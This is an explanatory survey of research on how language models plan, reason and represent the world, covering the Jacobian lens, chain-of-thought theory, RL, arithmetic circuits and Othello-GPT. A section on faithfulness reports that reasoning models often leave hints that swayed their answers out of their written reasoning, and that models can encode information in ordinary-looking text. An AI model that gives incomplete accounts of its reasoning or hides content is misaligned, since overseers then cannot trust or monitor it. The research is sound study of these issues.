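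The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense and leads up to the new word. This shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can build a line around a chosen ending, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the model chooses one without help. In the roughly half of poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

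Anthropic's researchers later found the same behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a piece of internal activity tends to make a model write. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" internally, the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning".

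Writing rhymes may lead models to plan further ahead than usual. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models as they reasoned in writing on various tasks. The researchers tried to predict each of the next eight tokens from a model's internal activity at one point. Their five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but they could predict further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern. This method looks for a particular token at a fixed distance, so it could miss cases where a model has chosen a word but not when to write it. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that models usually plan whole sentences.

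### Swapping an unspoken concept

The couplet was one of many experiments in which the Anthropic team replaced one unspoken concept with another. When Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, and the model answered "8". When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". When the model was asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens. After the team replaced "big" with "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

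The team tested 50 two-step factual questions in the same way, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model evidently used the intermediate concept, "spider", before it had computed the answer, "8". The researchers compared swapping the concept with swapping the answer itself, and swapping the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", swapping it would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

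Opus 4.5 correctly completed a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", with 49. At the last position, 21 was the first of the three results to reach the top of the lens's list, followed by 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled from 0 to 100) and then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these results mattered at the depths where the lens showed them. This sequence is closer to step-by-step calculation than the early answers Liu and colleagues found, but it comes from a single calculation in a much stronger model.

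The model can also use the same internal concept to answer different questions. Swapping the concept "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers differently, or that the lens may not capture how the model represents them.

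The researchers argue from such results that the concepts visible through the lens form a "workspace", a small store that many parts of the network can write to and read from. At any one position, it holds around 25 active word patterns, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

That small share seems to have a disproportionate effect. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers measured the activity that represented the intermediate concept without using the lens. They then split that activity into the part the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the first part redirected the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the rest from affecting the workspace in later layers.

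### What happens without the workspace

Many tasks don't seem to use the workspace, even when they depend on the same information. When asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, it named Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The researchers found something similar when the model tracked line length. When it only had to break lines at a consistent width, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65.

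To see which abilities need the workspace more generally, the team removed the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was likely to write next, so that they wouldn't just be deleting the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The effects on other tasks were very uneven:

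| Little or no loss, even with the widest range | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Summarising a text |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translating |
| Judging sentiment | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
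| | Writing sonnets |

The researchers describe the tasks the model can still do without the workspace as largely "automatic" and those it fails as requiring flexible reasoning. This fits the two-step questions well, but there is another way to read the table. The tasks on the left mostly involve choosing an option or copying from a text, while those on the right require the model to produce its own answer. Removing the workspace may therefore damage the model's ability to find suitable words, as well as its ability to combine steps. Sparing the likely next words reduces this problem, but it doesn't protect words the model will need later in a summary or a sonnet.

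Trivia questions fit the proposed division especially poorly. The paper classes one-step factual recall as automatic, yet many trivia questions seem to require little more than that. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary isn't always intuitive and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the workspace. But then the finding that automatic tasks survive would be true by definition.

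A swap might also have no effect even when the task does use the workspace. The team thinks the lens captures only part of whatever workspace the model has, so a model might represent a passage's language in a form that the lens misses and use that form to continue writing in Spanish. The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones, because they show that the model used a particular concept to reach a particular answer.

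The team also removed the workspace while Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to the model having less need to hold intermediate results internally when it writes them down.

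## Why does written reasoning make correct answers more likely?

A language model with 32 layers can carry out only so many operations in sequence before it has to output a token. Within a forward pass, the first layers can't use a result computed in the last ones, but writing the result down makes it available to them in the next pass. If the model writes "21" while working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the 21 becomes part of its input, and the next forward pass can start from it and use all 32 layers for the remaining steps.

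Writing out the intermediate answer helps even when a question needs only two steps. Biran and colleagues use the example of a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If a model first writes "John Lennon", it can start looking up his spouse in its first layer. If it doesn't, it may identify Lennon too late to have enough layers left for the second lookup.

### What the extra steps make possible

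Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row and a long list of rearrangements, then asks for the final order. No known method lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve this for lists of any length without writing out intermediate steps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an abstract version of this task and on two others that seem to require long sequences of steps. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out intermediate results, but otherwise they needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, didn't show this difference.

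In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. Some of the limits below depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

| Written steps for a prompt of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit shallow, highly parallel circuits |
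| About $\log n$ (roughly ten for 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a network of one-way roads connects two towns |
| About $n$ | Anything that requires reading the input once while remembering one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

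To prove that the written steps are enough, Merrill and Sabharwal make each token record one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. Attention heads use these records to retrieve what the machine last stored in a given place. In a related result, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with $T$ written steps can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, even if the transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision. With no limit on the length of the text, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

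The theorems about what written steps make possible show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Writing out the steps can also help training find such weights, as it did when Xu and colleagues trained models on 20-step maps.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each of $n$ steps is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are correct is

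$$P(\text{no errors})=p^n$$

If each reasoning step is correct 99% of the time, a 100-step chain has no errors only 37% of the time. Chains that long should usually fail if a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

But a model can read what it has written and correct it. If it repaired nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and all 100 steps would end up correct about 90% of the time. The strength of the objection depends on how well models notice their mistakes and whether they act on them.

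Ye, Xu and colleagues tested this in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models on artificial school maths problems, such as finding the number of backpacks in each classroom. The arithmetic was easy, so the main difficulty was calculating quantities in an order that worked. The models typically went wrong by writing "Define" and the name of a quantity before they had calculated everything it depended on, and they couldn't delete the name afterwards.

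These models were trained only on correct solutions. Yet in about 60% of the cases where they made this mistake, a probe could detect from their internal activity, right after they named the quantity, that it wasn't ready to calculate. The researchers suggest that a model has to consider many quantities before it names one, but can then focus its attention on whether that one is ready.

The team first used the probe to send a model back to the end of the previous sentence whenever it detected a mistake. On problems with 23 operations, more than any in training, this raised accuracy from about 78% to 80%. Even a perfect detector, with up to ten retries per solution, raised it only to 84%, since detecting a mistake doesn't identify the correct step.

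Training on mistakes and corrections worked much better. At each step of a solution, the team inserted a wrong start with 50% probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Models trained on this text reached 94–95% accuracy on the same kind of problem, even though the longer solutions meant they saw fewer problems in total. These models didn't learn to make mistakes half the time, and models trained with a 20% chance of a wrong start went back less than 0.3 times per solution on average.

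When the corrections were added only after ordinary training, adjusting a small part of the model helped little, but retraining all the weights worked if there was enough text with corrections. The experiments cover one kind of mistake in an artificial setting, but they show that next-token prediction can teach a model to repair its own reasoning. People usually delete their errors before publishing, so ordinary text contains few examples of mistakes being corrected.

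### Which sentences change the answer?

A reasoning model may write more than a hundred sentences before it answers, and some could be unnecessary. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence mattered in 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence $S$, the team let the model finish the solution 100 times with $S$ in place and 100 times from just before it. Among the second group, they kept the runs where the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. The sentence's importance is

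$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ kept})\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are the same.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier idea had the largest effects. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. In a simpler test, the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a model interrupted before a calculation doesn't yet have the result, but one that has chosen a plan and can continue will usually do the calculation anyway.

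One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each 6 takes four binary digits except the first, which is written as 110 without a leading zero. The model started with the obvious plan of counting four digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20. The error is in the plan and not the multiplication, so the model has to check the plan itself.

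Evidence from attention heads partly supported the same ranking. Certain heads focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. However, a sentence's score from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later text. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Planning sentences would probably matter less on easier problems, where almost any plan leads to the right answer.

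Stopping to check a solution helps only in the right place. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version further trained to solve maths problems. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the trained version wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. In one successful solution, "Wait" came right after the total of 404 + 405 and began a check for double counting. But when they made the base model write "Wait" each time it began a new heading straight after a formula, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. Such a heading often marks an ordinary transition, so the forced pause could interrupt reasoning that was going well.

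### When the text leaves out what mattered

Even if a model's written steps affect its answer, they may omit something else that affected it. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to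 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge a leaked answer key (79.4%).

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Judging the same responses by a second method raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often reasoning is faithful in general, though both studies found many omissions.

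Omissions may be especially common when a hint leads to a correct answer. Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final responses, so people who read only the final response are less likely to learn about the hint.

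*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments for C, and the model might then choose C because of those arguments. The written reasoning would omit the opinion but correctly report the arguments. Young also describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

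The theory of chain of thought suggests that the written reasoning must affect the answer when a calculation has more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, because the intermediate results then have to pass through the written tokens. Even then, a reader might misunderstand those results, since models can encode information in text that looks ordinary. A model can often choose between four options in one forward pass, so in those cases its reasoning could be a justification of an answer it has already chosen.

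Developers still have no common way of measuring faithfulness. In November, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish evaluations but use different methods, and that Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. It also found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

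Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raises accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new ways of reasoning or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

To find out what a base model can already do, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

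$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves each 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts, the trained model scores 50% and the base model almost 100%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports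 a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 29 problems that the model got right only after training, the base model solved each one within 64 attempts.

Distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning that a stronger model has written, had a different effect. Its training data can include solutions the model would never have produced itself. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested far outperformed its base model however many attempts they allowed.

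Standard reinforcement learning has no such outside source. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, cites a proof that the usual algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But training changes what a model can produce. After succeeding on easier problems, a model might solve a harder one once in a thousand attempts, and training could then reinforce that success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base version in this way. Other teams have reported that longer training expands what models can solve, and that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result.

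The dispute is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will find the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model will succeed 82% of the time. The base model could already produce the solution, but it would almost never do so in a few hundred attempts.

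In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a pattern that made the base model write that kind of sentence when they added it to the model's activity. Then, as the base model wrote solutions, they added a pattern wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, using the reasoning model's activity to choose which one.

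In the 2026 version of the study, this method closed about 76% of the gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over three maths tests. Changing the activity of the base version of Qwen2.5-32B at only 11.5% of tokens raised its score on school maths problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. The method closed only 11% of the gap between base models and distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

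With randomly chosen patterns, the method closed only 20–28% of the gap in the two models the researchers checked, so the timing and choice of each kind of sentence seem to matter. But the reasoning model made those choices throughout, and the researchers had fitted the patterns to its next tokens, so some of its knowledge could have entered that way. On the harder tests, the method closed only 50–60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could also be a failure of the method.

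In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations on the same pair of models. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 19.3%. If it had only made the base model's likely solutions more likely, sampling from the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power should have had about the same effect. This sampling recovered about a fifth of the gain on easier problems, but it did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME.

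The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at only 4% of positions, yet the replacements raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. In a sample of solutions to problems that the base model had failed, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Wait" were rare. So reinforcement learning probably teaches a model more than when to check its work.

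With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model's choices evidently helped on some problems that it rarely solved by itself, so its own pass@256 understates what it had learned. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written, since 256 attempts can't show everything the base model might write.

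## Does a correct answer show that the model has a sound method?

Reinforcement learning that checks only final answers rewards a right answer however the model reached it. A model that completes "44+22=" with "66" may have memorised that sum, followed a narrow rule that happens to work for these numbers, or used a procedure that works for any numbers. The output is the same in each case, so researchers have to change the question to tell these methods apart.

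A model that memorised the sum should fail on similar sums that its training text didn't contain. A narrow rule should work on only some new numbers. Adding each column without carrying, for example, correctly gives 66 for 44 + 22 but gives 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. A general procedure should get both right. It should also work when the sum is written in words, provided the model can convert the words into a form the procedure can use. A model with a world model should be able to handle a change in the situation, such as a closed street on a familiar route.

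### The same sums in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same method for numbers written as digits and as words by giving 13 base models the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in four formats. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits each, and the prompt included one solved example in the same format.

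| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

To find the neurons behind the answers, the researchers used attribution patching on pairs such as "44+22=" and "44-22=". For any prompt $z$, they measured the model's preference between two answers:

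$$m(z)=\log P(\hat y\mid z)-\log P(\hat y'\mid z)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the answer the model gave to the original sum and $\hat y'$ is the answer it gave when plus and minus were swapped. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so it also works in formats where the model is usually wrong. The model's digit circuit consists of the 1% of MLP neurons that did most to shift this preference on sums written in digits.

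The overlap in the table is the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. A value of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit also belong to the digit circuit. Two random sets, each containing 1% of all neurons, would share about 1% of their members.

Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in words. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result wasn't statistically significant.

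The digit circuit also helped predict which sums a model would get right. For each sum written in words, the team added up the attribution scores of the circuit's neurons. Higher totals were associated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

The model almost always got the sum wrong when the digit circuit contributed little, and was right more often when it contributed a lot, but could still easily fail. This may be because the model needs the circuit to add but can still go wrong when it reads the number words or writes the answer.

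Because attribution scores are only estimates, the team also patched the digit circuit directly. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch had more effect on sums the model had answered correctly than on those it had answered incorrectly. The effect of patching random neurons predicted correctness much less well.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit predicted whether an answer was correct at least as well as two probes trained to do so on 2,000 sums written in digits. But the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is much easier to measure, explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did in English (11.9% versus 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%). The circuit did add some information that the uncertainty measure lacked.

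A circuit found only from digit sums that Llama got wrong predicted almost nothing about sums written in words. That circuit may also have been noisier, because it came from 400 sums, while the successful one came from 1,600. When the team chose samples in which Llama was right 80% of the time, the circuit from any one format predicted correctness in all the others. The digit circuit is therefore useful mainly because models usually get digit sums right, and models probably use the same arithmetic circuit for every format, but to different degrees.

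De Varda and colleagues can't tell what this circuit computes. The research on arithmetic found that neurons can add correctly by combining many narrow rules, so a shared circuit needn't contain a general procedure. Failure in Italian also doesn't show that the method for digits is unsound, because the Italian words may not activate it.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A single network can get the same sums right by two different methods at different stages of training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this happening in one of the small transformers that Neel Nanda and others trained on modular addition. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training sums.

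The researchers tracked this change by ablation, switching off the components of the general method to see how well the network did from memory, then switching off everything else to test the general method alone. The general method developed while the network was still relying on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only once training had removed much of the memorised information. The rise happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of sums.

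Language models seem to keep both mechanisms for recalling memorized material and mechanisms for reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and others, who removed the weights that affect a model's predictions on only a few inputs. The models became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but they could still largely do logical reasoning and answer questions about a text in the prompt.

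A model can also have a sound method that a shortcut overrides. In tests of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that correctly processed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override this circuit. Models were more likely to accept a valid argument when it concluded that all apples are fruits than when it concluded that some apples are institutions. When a valid argument has a plausible conclusion, the circuit and the other mechanisms favour the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

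### What counts as a world model?

Researchers use the term "world model" in several ways, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that it has no single definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose one that can be tested. Suppose that $w$ is the state of a board game, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves given to the network, and $f_1$ is the computation up to some layer. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

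$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)\approx\varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the state, such as which player owns each square.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if the output doesn't already contain the description, because a task that required the description as output would force the network to represent it. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing the world model.

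Accuracy isn't part of this definition of a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences without having one. The definition also covers only the current state, so a network can meet it without being able to simulate what an action would do.

### A board inside the network

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that Kenneth Li and others trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs and flips them to the player's colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times.

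In one test, the researchers trained the network without any games that started with a particular opening move, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games, which it couldn't have memorised.

Linear probes at first failed to find the black and white discs in the network's activity. They could read almost every square once Nanda and others labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When researchers changed a disc in this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the changed board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

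A probe may sometimes compute the state itself instead of reading it from the model. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a test for this. MIT doctoral student Charles Jin trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot and used a probe to read the robot's position and direction. He then changed the meaning of the instructions to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, which suggests that the model itself had been tracking the robot.

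Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but that doesn't show how it determines who owns each square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many narrow rules in the network. For example, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 is the player's own, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

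Other neurons recognise arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and single neurons in three of the network's eight layers identified about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned only a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't exclude a more compact algorithm. This is consistent with the evidence for an internal board, because some of the rules compute the board state and others use it to find legal moves.

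It is also unclear what a "proper" algorithm would look like in a transformer. One reader of the report noted that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs many local checks, one after another. If a network ran them all in parallel, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. Another reader noted that working out the board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, which is too many for eight layers.

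The network chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers suggested that these errors might occur in rare positions that the rules don't cover, but they hadn't tested this.

### Maps that work until a road closes

Language models also represent facts about the real world in ways that linear probes can read. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Llama 2 represents historical periods and the longitude and latitude of places this way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say it would take more work to show that this is a learned world model. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, perhaps because texts about one town often mention its neighbours. The model may therefore have taken much of the map from its training text rather than working it out.

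Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes identified the spatial relation in each sentence almost perfectly. That alone isn't surprising, because each sentence names the relation.

When the researchers reduced the model's activity to a few dimensions, the patterns for "above" and "right" added up to within about 7 degrees of the pattern for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activity, the sum was 67 degrees off, so at most a small part of what the model represents is arranged like physical space.

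In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that gives good directions around Manhattan also has a good map of its streets. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on taxi routes written as turn-by-turn directions. Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers added detours.

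Models trained on random routes had more accurate maps than those trained on more purposeful routes. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* suggests that random routes may have exposed the models to a wider range of possible next steps, including turns onto streets that a driver taking the sensible route would never use.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the true street map. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) looked inside the model trained on random routes and found a highly accurate map of Manhattan. Interventions showed that the model used this map to navigate. Its errors came from the mechanisms that track its position on the map and guide it from there.

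A person with a perfect map can also get lost by misjudging where they are. Vafa's method can't distinguish this error from a bad map, because it uses only the routes. The later result covers only one of the models, so the others may have had poor maps. The distinction matters little to a passenger facing a closed road, since the directions fail either way.

### Right about pulleys for the wrong reason

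Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested models on pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines. The models were versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus released in 2023 or 2024. They were given each diagram as code for drawing it and had to estimate the system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

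Across 810 diagrams, the models gave the exact answer only 23–26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the true value, especially in GPT-4o, but depended most on the number of pulleys, so the models seem to have counted pulleys. This often gives roughly the right answer, because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater mechanical advantage.

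The researchers then paired each of 30 working systems with a useless one that had the same number of pulleys. When the parts of the useless system were scattered at random, four models chose the working system 81% of the time on average. When its parts were connected but the rope transferred no force to the weight, the two models still available for testing did no better than chance, at 51%. Evidently the models could recognise a jumbled diagram without being able to tell whether a connected system would work.

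The models' explanations did not reliably show their method either. In one case, GPT-4 correctly chose the working system but said it had more pulleys than the other, although both had three.

Researchers have since designed harder tests for newer models. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predictions about simulated worlds with many agents, and compares the quality of their intermediate predictions with their final answers. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol also receives a manual with the rules of the simulation and patterns from 447 other worlds, which should help show whether a model doesn't know the rules or fails to apply them. The physics study from July 2026 proposes requiring a model to start from unfamiliar phenomena and produce a theory that others can check. Both approaches make memorised answers less useful, but they assess what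 models write, not how they compute it.

### Is this understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the structures found inside language models amount to forms of understanding. They start from a common view in philosophy that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers strengthened it greatly, the model said that it was the bridge.
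- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them, as the modular addition network did.

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still object to the word "understand". An expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. Likewise, the fact that a probe can read an Othello board from a network's activity doesn't show that the network understands the game.

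Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form, that the stored layout resembles the real board, and that the network uses the stored board to choose moves. The last point is the most convincing, because a simple form might only make the board easier for researchers to read, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that nobody has shown whether the network uses the layout.

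Another objection is that models only apply procedures fixed during training and can't work out new ones. Beckmann and Queloz partly accepted this in 2025, citing the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a new rule from a few examples. Language models typically did poorly on these puzzles at the time. But they argued that a procedure fixed during training can still reflect a grasp of structure, as the one for modular addition does.

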